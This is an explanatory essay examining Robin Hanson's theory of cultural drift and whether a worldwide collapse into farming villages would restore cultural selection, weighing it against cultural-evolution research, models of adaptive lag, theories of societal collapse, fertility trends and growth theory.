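# Would a collapse into low-technology farming villages make humanity safer, and at what cost?

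## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that modern societies suffer from "cultural drift", meaning that their shared norms and values are moving away from what lets a society last. He uses "drift" for any change that selection doesn't keep in check, whereas in evolutionary theory it means only random change. On his account, until about three centuries ago most people lived in small, poor, largely separate farming communities, and a community whose customs went badly wrong shrank or was absorbed by its neighbours. States, markets and cheap travel have since merged those communities into a few large, rich, peaceful cultures that rarely die out, so a bad norm can persist for a long time before anything corrects it.

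One conceivable remedy is to undo the merger. If the world fell back to village life, the old process would restart and drift would end, at least for a while. But most of what people now value would be lost, and a great many people would die.

### Who raises the idea, and whether anyone wants it

In July 2026, while reviewing possible remedies, Hanson mentioned a collapse deep enough to revive "the simple harsh world of centuries ago". He dismissed both this and splitting the world into many insular units as "terrible or infeasible". He did not say which adjective applies to which option, though he presumably considers collapse the terrible one. The remedies he then took seriously all involve deliberately steering culture.

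He describes the option in a little more detail in *Nature, Culture, Or Law?*, which sorts the remedies for drift into the three categories in its title. Under "nature", people "sit back and wait for civilization collapse", which would bring back variety and selection "at least temporarily". The next civilisation might then drift and collapse too, and the cycle could repeat for a long time until one civilisation happens to find a better fix. Nobody plans the collapse in this version, and a person can expect it and believe it would restart selection without wanting it to happen.

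That is roughly Hanson's own position. He thinks the present civilisation is more likely than not to fall. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reports that at the Manifest conference in 2024 he described himself as "scared" by the prospect. He told the podcaster Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that he aims to save civilisation. His favourite remedy, set out in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, is a form of government by betting markets meant to prevent a collapse.

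In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson says that greatly reviving poverty, war and disease might help against drift, but "at obviously severe costs", and that this and the other changes he considers there might still not be enough. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* includes returns to premodern poverty and premodern war among eight possible ways to improve the four conditions that, in his theory, govern drift. When Hanson polled his followers on the eight, they rated the return of war as quite undesirable, but also as fairly likely and easy to achieve. The poll is weak evidence about anyone else's views, but even people inclined to take drift seriously do not seem to want war as a remedy.

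There appears to be no published case for bringing about a village collapse in order to end drift. Some of Hanson's readers have come closer than he has, arguing that every engineered remedy will probably fail and that humanity will get a painful reset, but they are more resigned to this outcome than in favor of it. Writers who discuss a return to farming life tend to start from other worries. In *Babylonian Banter*, a follow-up to an exchange about agrarianism, Murphy imagines sorting people into a hundred bins by how viable they think modernity is, and puts himself and his correspondent in the last one. Someone can share that doubt without holding any view about selection between cultures. The idea is therefore best judged as a prediction about what a collapse would do, since nobody prominent is defending it as a policy.

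### Know-how that nobody invented

The prediction rests on a theory of cultural evolution, which is how learned behaviour, norms and know-how change as people copy one another, variations arise, and some individuals and groups succeed more than others. The theory is older and much better established than Hanson's use of it. Anthropologists developed most of it, and economists have begun to use it. Nunn (2022), for example, argues in *History as Evolution* that it can inform the study of economic history and long-run growth.

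A cooking habit shows how the process works. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the anthropologist Henrich (2023) describes traditional recipes in the Americas that add wood ash to maize meal. Maize contains niacin, a vitamin, in a form the body cannot use. The alkaline ash releases the niacin, which protects people who live on maize from pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. The cooks do not know this. When researchers asked about the ash, people said it was just their custom and the dish did not need it.

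No single cook could have worked this out, because she would have had to trace a disease to a nutrient she could not see and then find an additive that released it. Some people probably put ash in their maize for some other reason or for none, they and their children did better than others, and the habit spread because people copy those who do well. Henrich calls the long-run version of this process cumulative cultural evolution. Each generation inherits a body of knowledge, recombines and filters it, much of the time without noticing, and passes on a larger and more useful one.

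A custom can be vital even if the people who keep it can't explain why. A reformer who dropped the ash as superstition would have made her neighbours ill. This is the main reason Hanson distrusts people who set out to change norms on principle. But not every old custom is wise, and Henrich stresses that the same habits of copying can also spread harmful practices.

The other consequence is that intelligence achieves little without inherited local knowledge. Henrich illustrates this with a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain, who set off across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854 against the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they could not make a working substitute when their fishhook broke, and they poisoned themselves on local plants and animals. Six had died by the time a British survey party, with Cuna guides and canoes,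 found the rest. For the same reason, a collapse of industry would not simply leave village life behind. The farmers of 1700 had customs and skills fitted to their own soil and climate, and a population would not acquire these just because it lost its power stations.

"Adaptive" here means helping a culture to persist and spread, and does not imply moral approval. Hanson's examples of adaptive cultures today are the Amish and the Haredim, religious communities that limit contact with outsiders and have many children. He respects them as neighbours, but he told Ivan that they do not value open intellectual inquiry, which is what he prizes most in his own culture.

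### Habits and shared norms

Hanson worries about drift in shared norms, the rules and values that a whole society holds and that one member cannot easily change alone. The standard examples are norms on marriage, children and authority. He does not think that all of culture is drifting, and he agrees that innovation in technology and business is at record rates. A person can switch to an electric car, and a firm can try a new way of keeping accounts, without asking anyone else to change. Good ideas of this kind spread, and bad ones quickly disappear.

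He compares a society to a company. If a firm requires certain paperwork whenever it dismisses someone, a manager who dislikes the rule cannot try a different one alone. Competition can still improve the rule, but only if other firms have different rules and those with worse rules lose business. Selection between cultures works the same way. Some whole societies grow and others copy them, while the rest shrink, die out or merge into a neighbour. This process needs many separate societies.

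The line is blurrier for societies than for firms. Ivan objected that finance departments in different companies may learn more from each other than from the engineers in their own company. Hanson accepted that the relevant unit varies by behaviour and can be a family, a city, a nation or, for a few behaviours, the whole world. Whether a norm counts as shared is therefore a matter of degree. Nobody forbids a couple in a rich country to have six children, but doing so is very hard when everyone around them expects parents to start late and give each child a great deal of attention. Hanson counts both expectations among the shared norms that are reducing births.

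Not every visible difference between groups counts as variety in his sense. He told Ivan that fans of Harry Potter and fans of *The Lord of the Rings* marry, work and raise children in much the same way, so they will succeed or fail together. The difference between them would matter a great deal if all the Harry Potter fans became celibate.

The distinction reveals a trade-off in the proposal. Henrich's work suggests that larger and better connected populations accumulate know-how faster and can sustain more complex technology. Hanson agrees, and says that a few big cultures are good for innovations that individuals can adopt one at a time. Breaking the world into villages would create many more cultures for selection to act on. But even if the theory is entirely right, it would also slow or reverse the growth of practical knowledge, which is the part of cultural evolution that is still going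 well.

### What counts as a village collapse

The loss of a government, or a bad century, does not amount to a village collapse.

Collapse here means a worldwide loss of industry, states and long-distance exchange that leaves mostly small, self-sufficient farming communities. Hanson's description of 1700 to Ivan is a fair guide to the end state. About a thousand people lived in and around a village and supplied most of their own needs, while their imperial rulers took taxes and conscripts but cared little how they lived. In *What If Culture Is Unstable?* he supposes that competition with local rivals keeps such poor, small societies functioning, which is why the argument involves villages and not merely smaller countries.

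The fall of a state is a far smaller event. *Theories and Models* repeats Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, which can happen in a single region. Luke Kemp's *A People's History of Collapse* describes how Cahokia, a North American city with a priestly ruling class, lost half its people within fifty years. Just over a century later, the city and the land for hundreds of kilometres to its south-east were empty, while life continued elsewhere on the continent.

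Readers of some historians conclude that collapse is not so bad, and they may be right about the fall of a state. *The People's History of Collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that an ordinary Roman farmer paid heavy taxes and often got little in return. But that farmer already knew how to feed a family. Most people alive today depend on industry and trade for their food, so the Roman example should not reassure them.

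Extinction is the other extreme, since it ends everything, including drift. In permanent stagnation, people survive, perhaps for a very long time, but never regain industrial technology and large-scale society. Philosophers who study the long-term future use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Lasting stagnation in villages would normally qualify, but a collapse into villages followed by recovery would not, however many people it killed.

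A permanent collapse would keep drift from returning, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Recovery would bring back the trade, travel and wealth that Hanson blames for drift, so the proposal works only if, as in Hanson's cycle, some later civilisation recovers and then handles its culture better than this one has.

### Safe from what?

"Safer" could mean safer from drift, from extinction or from dangerous technology, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

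A society is safe from drift if its norms stay adaptive. A world of villages might meet that standard while its people lived short, hungry lives. Discussing drift, Hanson told Ivan, "I don't think extinction is the main risk here." In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the essay he wrote after the interview, Ivan says he at first found the predicted fall "positively relaxing" compared with a one-in-six chance of human extinction this century. He then concluded that anyone who values wealth, individual autonomy or the norm against hitting children has a stake in keeping the present civilisation going. Someone who mainly fears extinction needs to know whether scattered villages would survive disasters that a rich world might prevent, and the theory of drift does not address that question.

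A world of farming villages might also be safer because it would make few new technological discoveries. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building, so each discovery brings a period in which society cannot yet handle the harm. They do not conclude that technology should be abandoned. They attribute the problem to society's lost ability to absorb the shocks, and they criticise people who forget how much they owe to technology.

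### What the idea would have to show

A village collapse counts as a route to safety only if it meets four conditions. First, a worldwide fall would have to break up states and long-distance exchange, then stop while farmers were still alive in most regions. Second, it would have to cure drift. For that, the survivors' communities would have to differ in their deeper norms and the better norms would have to win out, and poverty alone guarantees neither. Third, the cure would have to last at least long enough for something to change before large, rich societies return. Fourth, the benefits would have to justify the lives and the future lost, given the damage drift would otherwise do and what gentler remedies could achieve.

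## How shared norms are said to drift

A collapse into villages can correct drift only if drift is happening. Hanson argues that it is, because selection, in culture as in biology, works only under certain conditions, and these have become much worse since 1700. His argument does not start from any particular norm being bad.

### Four conditions

Hanson asked Ivan to picture every possible culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way cultures can differ. Cultures in one part of that space, the adaptive region, grow and split, while those outside it shrink and disappear. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and cultures move as people alter their customs for all sorts of reasons. On Hanson's account, selection has to stop cultures from getting worse before it can improve them. That requires enough cultures to stay in the region to replace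 the ones that leave.

Whether cultures keep norms that suit their conditions depends on how many different cultures there are, how much better the well-adapted ones fare, how fast those conditions change, and how much cultures drift on their own. Hanson compares this to driving. A slow car on a gently curving road in good light stays on the road, but a car going fast enough around sharp enough bends in thick enough fog will crash.

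Hanson thinks norms were easy to keep on course in 1700, when by his estimate there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Governments then combined these cultures into nations. His example is France in the late 1800s, where the state imposed a common language, common measures and a single market on villages that often didn't want them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a professor of Catalan philology who complains that many French grandparents and grandchildren now speak different languages. Nation-building left perhaps one or two hundred cultures in the world, and over the last century their elites have largely merged into one. Hanson says that ambitious young people from any country now try to convince him that they would fit into any international organisation. When Ivan pressed him for a number, he said someone might still count ten cultures.

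Selection among cultures has also weakened. A village in 1700 had so little to spare that a harmful marriage custom could leave it unable to survive the next war, famine or epidemic. Today's few big cultures seldom face such threats to their survival. Hanson's most recent clear example of a culture losing outright is Austria's, after the First World War. Groups still differ in how many children they have, but those differences take centuries to have much effect.

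The conditions that norms have to suit now change faster. The world economy used to double about every thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty. People have moved from farms to cities and from factories to offices within a few generations, and norms that suited one way of life may not suit the next.

Cultures also change faster. Peasants mostly tried to do what their parents had done. In *Our Rationality Future*, Hanson says that around 1900 elites set out to remake culture through abstract reasoning. High schools and colleges then put young people together for years at a time, and youth movements followed. In his surveys, the young win at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old. Hanson accepts that norms need to change in a fast-changing world, but he objects that activists pick their causes for reasons that have little to do with whether the society will last. He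 summed this up in the title of a September 2026 post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*.

The direction of all four changes is hard to dispute, but the size of the first one is doubtful. Hanson insists that the number of groups that could vary a given norm separately is what counts. A French village in 1700 might have had its own harvest customs and dialect, but it could not allow divorce, because the Catholic Church forbade it across much of Europe. Hanson mentions Christianity as an exception to his picture of 1700 but does not pursue the point. The exception matters because religions and empires spread rules about marriage, children and authority more widely than almost anything else, and these are the norms he is most worried about. The fall in variety for these norms may be much smaller than his figures suggest.

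### How far behind a culture can fall

Evolutionary biologists have a simple model of a population adapting to a moving target. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published a well-known version in 1993 to study how fast an environment can change before a species falls too far behind and dies out. The model makes Hanson's argument more precise and shows where the argument is weak.

A species has traits such as body size, and a set of cultures has traits such as the usual age of marriage. At any time, some value of a given trait is best, and that value moves by an amount k each generation. The variance of the trait, σ², measures how widely members of the population differ. Vs measures how weakly selection acts against members far from the best value. When Vs is large, they do nearly as well as those close to it.

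In each generation selection closes a share of the gap between the population's average and the best value. That share is roughly σ²/Vs, so it is bigger when there is more variety to choose from and when selection is harsher. Suppose the target starts to move. At first it pulls away, because a fixed share of a small gap is a small step. As the gap widens the steps get longer, until the average moves exactly as fast as the target does. At that point

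k = (σ²/Vs) × lag, and therefore lag = k·Vs/σ².

The population trails the target at a constant distance. That distance is larger when the target moves faster, and smaller when there is more variety or stronger selection.

Suppose k rises 50-fold, in line with the change in economic doubling times, while variety falls 10-fold and selection becomes 10 times weaker. The last two figures are made up. The steady lag would then be 50 × 10 × 10 = 5,000 times what it was. The best reason to consider these changes together is that their effects multiply.

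But a gap 5,000 times its old size would take a very long time to build up. If selection used to close a tenth of the gap in each generation, then with a tenth of the variety and a tenth of the selective pressure, it would now close a thousandth. If all the changes had happened at once in 1700, the gap would be about 51 times its old size ten generations later, or about now. The faster-moving target alone would have widened the gap about 33-fold by now, and 50-fold in the end, even with the old variety and harsh selection still in place. So on these numbers, the speed of change explains most of the misfit so far, while lost variety and weak selection mainly keep the gap from ever closing. More cultures and harsher lives would therefore not restore the old fit unless change also slowed.

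In the model, a large lag still matters when selection is forgiving. The growth lost to a lag is the lag squared divided by twice Vs. If selection weakens 10-fold and nothing else changes, the lag eventually becomes 10 times larger, and so does the lost growth. Under the old, harsher selection, a lag that size would reduce growth by 100 times as much as the original lag did. A culture that built up a large lag while mistakes did little harm would therefore be badly placed if life turned hard again.

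None of these numbers measures an actual culture. Nobody knows how much the best age to marry changes when the economy doubles, and sometimes it may not change at all. The variance measures how much cultures differ, not how many there are, so ten societies can have as much variance as ten thousand.

The number of cultures also matters because survival depends partly on luck. Suppose one culture in a thousand happens to have customs suited to future conditions. Among 100,000 cultures, about a hundred would fit, and they could grow and fill the space the others leave. Among 100 cultures, the chance that even one fits is a little under 10 percent, and a single world culture would have one chance in a thousand.

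A single culture has no rivals to replace it when it goes wrong, so if its norms change at random, nothing pulls them back. Its typical distance from the starting point then grows with the square root of time. After 100 random steps of equal size it will be about 10 steps away, and after 400 steps about 20. A culture that took every step in the same direction would be 100 steps away after 100 steps, but many random steps cancel out.

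Recent change in the West looks more like the second case. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson describes asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods since 1400, then to score each change as a move toward the style of foragers, toward the style of farmers, or neither. In the last century, 89 percent of the changes that could be classified went toward the forager style. The tendency was weaker in the two centuries before that. The method is rough, since the same models chose and graded the examples, and they were trained on texts that already include the forager theory. But if the result is even roughly right, norms have moved mostly in one direction, rather than at random as the word "drift" suggests. That would carry a culture away from its old norms much faster than random change, and it suggests a common cause.

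### Species and firms

Hanson uses two analogies to argue that the smaller set of things a whole society has to share is worth worrying about, even while technology and business practice are improving quickly. Both are meant to show that what a group has in common matters more than it seems to.

Members of a species must share certain basic features to breed with one another. Those features cannot vary much within the species, so they improve mainly when some species outlast others. Coral reefs, rainforests and rivers are divided into small habitats, each with its own species that have few members. Hanson told Ivan that more of today's life descends from these fragmented habitats than from large open ones, even though a species with fewer members has fewer chances to produce a useful new trait. He infers that selection between species has mattered more than selection within them.

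He says the same of firms. A big company can spread a good idea through all its divisions, while a small one has to wait for ideas to reach it from competitors. Yet he says industries made up of many small firms innovate more overall, and he takes this to suggest that competition between corporate cultures matters more than improvement within each one.

The evidence for both claims is hard to trace. In *Reason's Overreach*, Hanson says there is "good data" for species and for firms, and presumes the pattern holds for large cultures too, but he names no study. When Ivan asked how big the effect is in species, Hanson called it substantial and said he would have to go back to the papers.

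Part of the species claim has decent evidence behind it. Peter Turchin, who studies the evolution of societies, describes work by Fernandes Martins and colleagues on a group of small shrimp-like animals. Species whose males competed most intensely for mates were ten times as likely to go extinct as species whose males competed little. So a trait can help each male against his rivals and still make the species more likely to die out, and selection between species will then work against it. Hanson's argument depends on this kind of process, but the result has no bearing on whether small, separated groups produce better designs than large ones.

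Reefs and forests may also be rich in species for a simpler reason. Oceanbites' *Moving costs* explains that habitats with a lot of three-dimensional structure contain more niches. Those niches could have led life to diversify there even if selection between species had little effect. Counting descendant species also favors lines that split often, as well as those that succeed. A line that divides into fifty similar beetle species gets a higher count than one that produces three species of elephant. And small isolated species have often done very badly when they met competitors from larger places. On many islands, flightless birds died out soon after rats and cats arrived.

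The claim about firms is no better established. Economists have argued about it since at least the 1940s, when Joseph Schumpeter held that large firms with some market power do much of the innovating. Even if Hanson is right about firms, they differ from societies in ways that make selection easier. Firms often fail, profits show fairly quickly which ones are doing well, and competitors can hire away the people who know how a firm works.

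Nunn counts selection between human groups among the evolutionary ideas that help to explain warfare, state formation and cooperation, though researchers disagree about how much of human history it accounts for. But if it shaped states, it also helped to produce the merger that Hanson regrets. He told Ivan that nation-states built integrated markets to become richer, pay for bigger armies and beat their enemies. Villages that stayed separate lost, so competition between groups favoured larger groups and reduced the variety that such selection depends on.

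### What falling birth rates show

Hanson came to the theory while looking for reasons that births were falling in much of the world. He found about half a dozen cultural trends that each reduce births, and was puzzled that so many were doing so at once. He now treats low fertility as a symptom, and says other norms would still go wrong even if some policy fixed the birth rate. He still relies on it more than any other symptom, because it is easy to measure and because a culture that stays well below replacement and attracts no newcomers must eventually disappear.

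An economist might explain these trends without assuming that norms have drifted, as sensible responses by people everywhere to new conditions. A common cause would produce several trends in the same direction, and there are obvious candidates. Contraception lets couples have sex without having children. Children in cities are expensive to educate and bring in no farm labour. When women can earn good wages, families give up more income during the years spent raising children. Births have dropped in countries as different as Iran, Brazil and South Korea.

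Wealth and contraception can't be the whole explanation, because the Haredim of Israel live in a rich country with modern medicine and still have very large families. Norms must also matter a great deal. The two explanations are compatible, since wealth may have moved the target while norms failed to follow, which is the lag in the moving-target model. Biologists call such a misfit between inherited traits and a changed environment "mismatch", and Nunn includes it among the ideas that economic historians can use.

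But mismatch is a weaker claim than Hanson's. His claim requires that norms went wrong, or stayed wrong, because cultures lost variety and selective pressure, and the timing in France does not support this. French births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before the state finished absorbing its peasants into a national culture. By his account, there were still many separate cultures at that time, and life was still harsh enough that mistakes had serious consequences. A village culture of 1700 that suddenly got modern wages and the contraceptive pill might have cut its births just as fast.

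It isn't clear that low fertility is maladaptive for a culture, as opposed to a family line. Cultures spread through copying as well as through births, and in a modern economy many of the people whom others copy spent their twenties studying and working. A norm of having few children, and having them late, can therefore spread widely even though its followers leave few descendants, as it has in recent decades.

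Ivan raised a version of this objection. He pointed out that European cities before about 1800 were population sinks but lasted for centuries because people kept arriving from the countryside. Many of his friends in San Francisco and New York have few children but come from large families, and he saw no reason why this could not continue forever. Hanson replied that the flow depends on people having a large, attractive culture to join. Someone who leaves the Amish today can join a rich society of hundreds of millions. Once that society has shrunk enough, people who leave high-fertility groups will have much less to join, and they will not rebuild a high civilisation merely by leaving.

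That is a fair answer if the shrinking happens, but it makes the evidence from fertility depend on a forecast. So far, the figures show that people who hold modern norms have too few children to replace themselves. The culture may still be reproducing itself by other means, and the figures are only weak evidence about why the norms changed.

If Hanson is right and the Amish do replace today's dominant culture, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects, this would be selection working normally, with a more adaptive culture displacing a less adaptive one. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that its successors would throw away, just as Romans who loved Roman culture had reason to fear the Christian one. This concedes much of the objection. On his account, cultural evolution continues but has become so slow that a civilisation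 can go a long way wrong before being replaced, and the people who should mind are mainly those attached to that civilisation.

### Correcting mistakes without waiting for selection

People often correct bad norms without selection, though the argument so far assumes that only selection can correct them. People who learned to make vaccines did not have to wait for an epidemic to wipe out the societies without them. Smoking was normal across the rich world in 1950. Researchers then found that smokers died younger than non-smokers, and over the following decades taxes, bans and disapproval changed the norm without any society having to collapse first.

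Hanson argues that reason depends on data, which are plentiful for decisions that many people make often and whose results are easy to see. Smoking would be an easy case by this account, because millions of smokers lived alongside millions of non-smokers and the two groups could be compared. When everyone in a society shares a norm, no such comparison is possible within it. The norm's effects may work through how people respond to one another, which is hard to observe, and may take generations to appear. The larger the group and the slower the change, the fewer cases anyone can learn from. Reformers also tend to ask whether a change would reduce suffering or make people happier, but seldom whether a society that adopted it would last.

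There is some historical support for Hanson's view. He says selection "didn't document its code", meaning that it left no record of why customs worked. People who reasoned about inherited customs therefore mostly made up plausible explanations, and those who acted on them typically fared badly. Cooks who put ash in their maize, for example, could not have defended the practice against a clever critic. Hanson doubts that modern reformers are in a much better position. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) worries that something other than reason mostly drives today's rapid changes in basic norms.

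One reader of *Reason's Overreach* answered that people underrate their ability to cope with slow changes because they imagine the whole effect arriving at once. If farmland fails over several decades, farming can move north. The same may be true of norms, since people have time to notice a harm that takes a century to appear.

Hanson's own account of history offers a stronger reply. He told Ivan that liberal values probably spread over the last few centuries because the most successful societies were liberal and everyone else was afraid of being left behind. This was selection between cultures, and it changed some of the deepest shared norms within generations rather than millennia. It worked through copying, and most of the countries that changed their norms survived, so the rarity of cultural death is a poor measure of how strong selection is. But each country that imitates the leader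 leaves one fewer alternative to learn from. Copying also favors traits that are visible from abroad, such as wealth and military power, which may not be what keeps a society going for five hundred years.

Hanson illustrates how little variety remains in the world's norms with the ban on selling organs, which only Iran breaks. But even one exception can be informative, and Iran's system has run for decades and is open to study. Most other countries reject organ sales on moral grounds, so better evidence from Iran might not change their policies.

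This suggests that the obstacle is often unwillingness, and Hanson more or less agrees in *Rational Culture*. He imagines people who treat the values they grew up with as provisional. They would study every known culture and how it fared, work out which values were likely to be adaptive in their own circumstances, and try many sets of values at once. He thinks such cultures could improve far faster than blind selection allows, and would probably outcompete the rest. But he thinks almost nobody wants to live like that. Even people who call themselves rationalists mostly take their culture's values as given and reason about how to achieve them.

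Hanson allows that thinking might do what selection does, but he holds that people won't let it overrule the values they care about most. That is a claim about how people behave now, and it could turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation", so he evidently thinks such ways might exist.

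Fertility is a good test of this because governments publish the number of births every year, and many of them want it to be higher. Hanson pointed out to Ivan that China's rulers know about the problem and have more power over their citizens than most governments do, yet have done nothing on the scale it would take. Ivan noted that raising births is part of the country's new five-year plan. If any country finds a policy that works, others can copy it within a few years. Otherwise, the correction will have to come more slowly, as low-fertility populations shrink and groups such as the Amish take their place.

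## Two ways down: sudden catastrophe and slow decline

The world could reach village life suddenly, through some catastrophe, or gradually, as populations shrink and industries close. Hanson lists collapse among the possible cures for drift, and he seems to mean a sudden one. But he expects a gradual decline, which would probably not lead to a world of separate villages.

Wars, epidemics, droughts and invasions have helped to bring down states, but states usually survive such shocks. *Theories and Models* criticises single-cause explanations of collapse for ignoring this. The Minoans of Crete had lived through earthquakes before the ones that supposedly destroyed their civilisation, and Rome had fought off invaders for centuries. Shortages usually make a society more organised at first, because people respond with new rules, officials and inventions. A good theory has to explain why a society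 that coped with earlier droughts could not cope with a later one.

### Falling returns on complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave the best-known answer in his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. A society solves problems by becoming more complex. It adds officials, specialists, roads, laws and armies, and each uses food and labour every year. People tackle the easy problems first, so early additions bring more benefit than later ones.

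Suppose a kingdom's first thousand officials run irrigation works that feed 50,000 extra people. A second thousand improve the works and feed another 5,000, and a third thousand feed only 500 more. Since officials also have to eat, the third thousand consume more food than they add. The kingdom is still much better fed than it would be with no officials, but it has less to spare when the rains fail. A province that is taxed to support the third thousand and gets little back may leave. Tainter therefore sees collapse as partly a way of saving resources, because people drop arrangements that have come to use more resources than they return.

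He thought modern societies face the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's review of the book, repeats some of his figures. Each dollar of investment yielded 18 percent less energy in 1976 than in 1960, after inflation, and American scientists produced fewer patents each over the twentieth century. These figures are old, and falling returns in one field needn't mean falling returns overall, since a discovery sometimes opens a new field full of easy problems.

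The reviewer mainly objects that a state could stop growing at its best size. Tainter answers that new stresses keep arriving and that people in a crowded country can't spread out, so they have to organise further. The reviewer finds this weak and pieces together a better answer from remarks elsewhere in the book, which is that a state's complexity is easy to add but hard to remove. Citizens come to expect whatever the state gave them last year, and every new tax produces new ways of avoiding it, which the state needs more officials to stop.

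The reviewer also doubts that one theory can explain both the Maya, whose population seems to have outgrown its food supply, and Rome, which was short of people when it fell. Tainter has probably identified a common way for societies to lose their margin for error, but nobody can use his theory to predict when a society will collapse or how far.

### How far past societies fell

Rome grew by conquest. Each new province yielded loot once and then needed governors and garrisons for centuries. Cicero complained in 66 BC, probably with some exaggeration, that only the province of Asia brought in more than it cost. Later emperors debased the coinage to pay their soldiers, and taxes rose until peasants abandoned their land. The western empire broke up in the fifth century. Kemp (2025) reports in *Goliath's Curse* that the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000.

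The effects were very uneven. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, who might have grown up in a prosperous market town with coins, soldiers and bathhouses. By sixty, she would have lived in a country with no large towns and no currency. Over the same years, an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little more than a change in who collected taxes. The eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years, and Latin and the Christian church outlived the western half.

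Cahokia fell further. It had 10,000 to 15,000 people at its height, and nobody rebuilt it after they left. Kemp says the Native Americans of the area have no stories about it. But much of the wider culture that Cahokia pioneered continued in other communities for centuries.

Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico, is an example of falling returns. From about AD 900, farmers there traded with communities at other altitudes, whose harvests came at different times of year, so one place could make up for another's bad season. Communities that joined the network later mostly had the same weather as existing members, so they took resources to support but added little protection against bad harvests. The average distance between the Great Houses, the buildings that stored the surplus, fell from 54 to 31 kilometres. By about 1200, possibly after a drought, the network was gone, and a century later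 farmers had left most of the region.

The collapses at Chaco and around Cahokia went past the village stage and left large areas with hardly any farmers. Many people could survive by walking to somewhere better, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed at once.

### Why nobody could choose where a collapse stops

No collapse has ever been worldwide. The closest case is the Late Bronze Age collapse, when a network of trading states around the eastern Mediterranean broke down in less than a century, starting in about 1200 BC. But even then, Egypt survived in a weaker form, and the Shang dynasty was flourishing in China.

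Past states have lasted 326 years on average, by Kemp's count, and most of them ended without a societal collapse. Tainter's explanation is that stronger neighbours take a failing state's territory, as happened to the Byzantine Empire. A group of states collapses only if all of them run out of strength at the same time. The Maya cities competed for centuries by raising more people and building bigger monuments, and then the same bad harvests hit all of them. States now occupy almost all habitable land, so Tainter concluded that the next collapse would have to be global.

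The reviewer regards the break-up of the Soviet Union, three years after the book came out, as a clear failure of this prediction. But the Soviet Union split into fifteen states with their own armies, schools and power stations. Although many people suffered badly in the 1990s, none of these states fell back to village life.

A collapse into farming villages would have to bring down every industrial state. If even one survived, it could trade with the villages, help them rebuild or conquer them, and any of these would end their isolation. The shock would have to be severe enough to destroy the most resilient state, yet mild enough to leave farmers alive in most regions, including those least able to cope. Since past collapses hit some places far harder than others, there may be no level of damage that does both. Nobody could stop the collapse at the right point either, because that would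 take working governments, transport and food reserves, all of which the collapse would destroy.

People today would also start from a very different position than the Romans did. As Kemp points out, about 90 percent of the Roman Empire's population were rural farmers, so village life could carry on without the empire. More than half of humanity now lives in cities. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and farmers depend on fossil fuels to grow them in such quantities. Hundreds of millions of small farmers in Africa and Asia still grow much of what they eat. They would probably manage best, though many buy fertiliser and seed.

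Tainter's reasoning suggests that a modern collapse would stop well short of village life if people had any control over it. He argues that people give up complexity until what remains is worth maintaining. Very little of the empire was worth maintaining to a Roman farmer, but people in Cairo or Chicago would find water mains and grain shipments worth almost any effort to keep or restore. The world would be reduced to village life only if those efforts failed everywhere.

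### The decline Hanson expects

Hanson forecasts a much slower decline. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes several centuries of economic decline, starting in about forty years, with a pause in innovation. He told Ivan that population would fall first, then the economy, then the rate of innovation. Liberal values would go next, since countries would no longer need them to keep up with their rivals. Insular high-fertility groups would lose little by refusing new technology, because little of it would appear. Over several centuries they would replace the present civilisation, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire.

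The fall in population is fairly likely. Dean Spears, an economist who studies population, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the world average is now 2.3 children per woman. United Nations demographers expect the average to fall to 2 in 2064 and the population to peak in 2084, about twenty years after Hanson expects the economy to start shrinking.

Even a steep fall after the peak would take a long time. If the population peaked at ten billion and women then had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be nearly 30 percent smaller than the last. The population would take about two centuries to fall to one billion, roughly its level in 1800.

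### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The claim that innovation would stall comes from standard growth theory. In *The End of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) works out what happens in such theories if the population shrinks.

In his model, living standards depend on A, the stock of ideas. Everyone can use an idea at once, so a recipe for making steel serves a billion people as well as it serves a thousand. New ideas come from people, whose number is N. In a simplified form, the key equation is

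growth rate of A = α·N / A^β.

Here α measures how good people are at finding ideas, and β measures how much harder the search gets as the easy ideas run out. A growing population can make up for the growing difficulty, and living standards can then rise indefinitely. If N instead shrinks by a constant share η each year, growth fades toward zero and the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling:

highest A = A today × (1 + β·g/η)^(1/β),

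where g is the growth rate of ideas at the start.

Suppose that ideas and living standards now grow by 2 percent a year, and that the population starts to shrink by 1 percent a year. If β is 3, the ceiling on living standards is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times today's level, and the population halves every seventy years. If ideas did not get harder to find, the ceiling would be about 7.4 times today's level. Jones also finds that even the best policies can fail to prevent this outcome if they come too late.

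He cautions that his result is not a forecast. Artificial intelligence might take over much of the search for ideas, or medicine might cut death rates so far that the population grows despite low fertility. High-fertility groups might also become a larger share of the population, which is how Hanson expects the decline to end.

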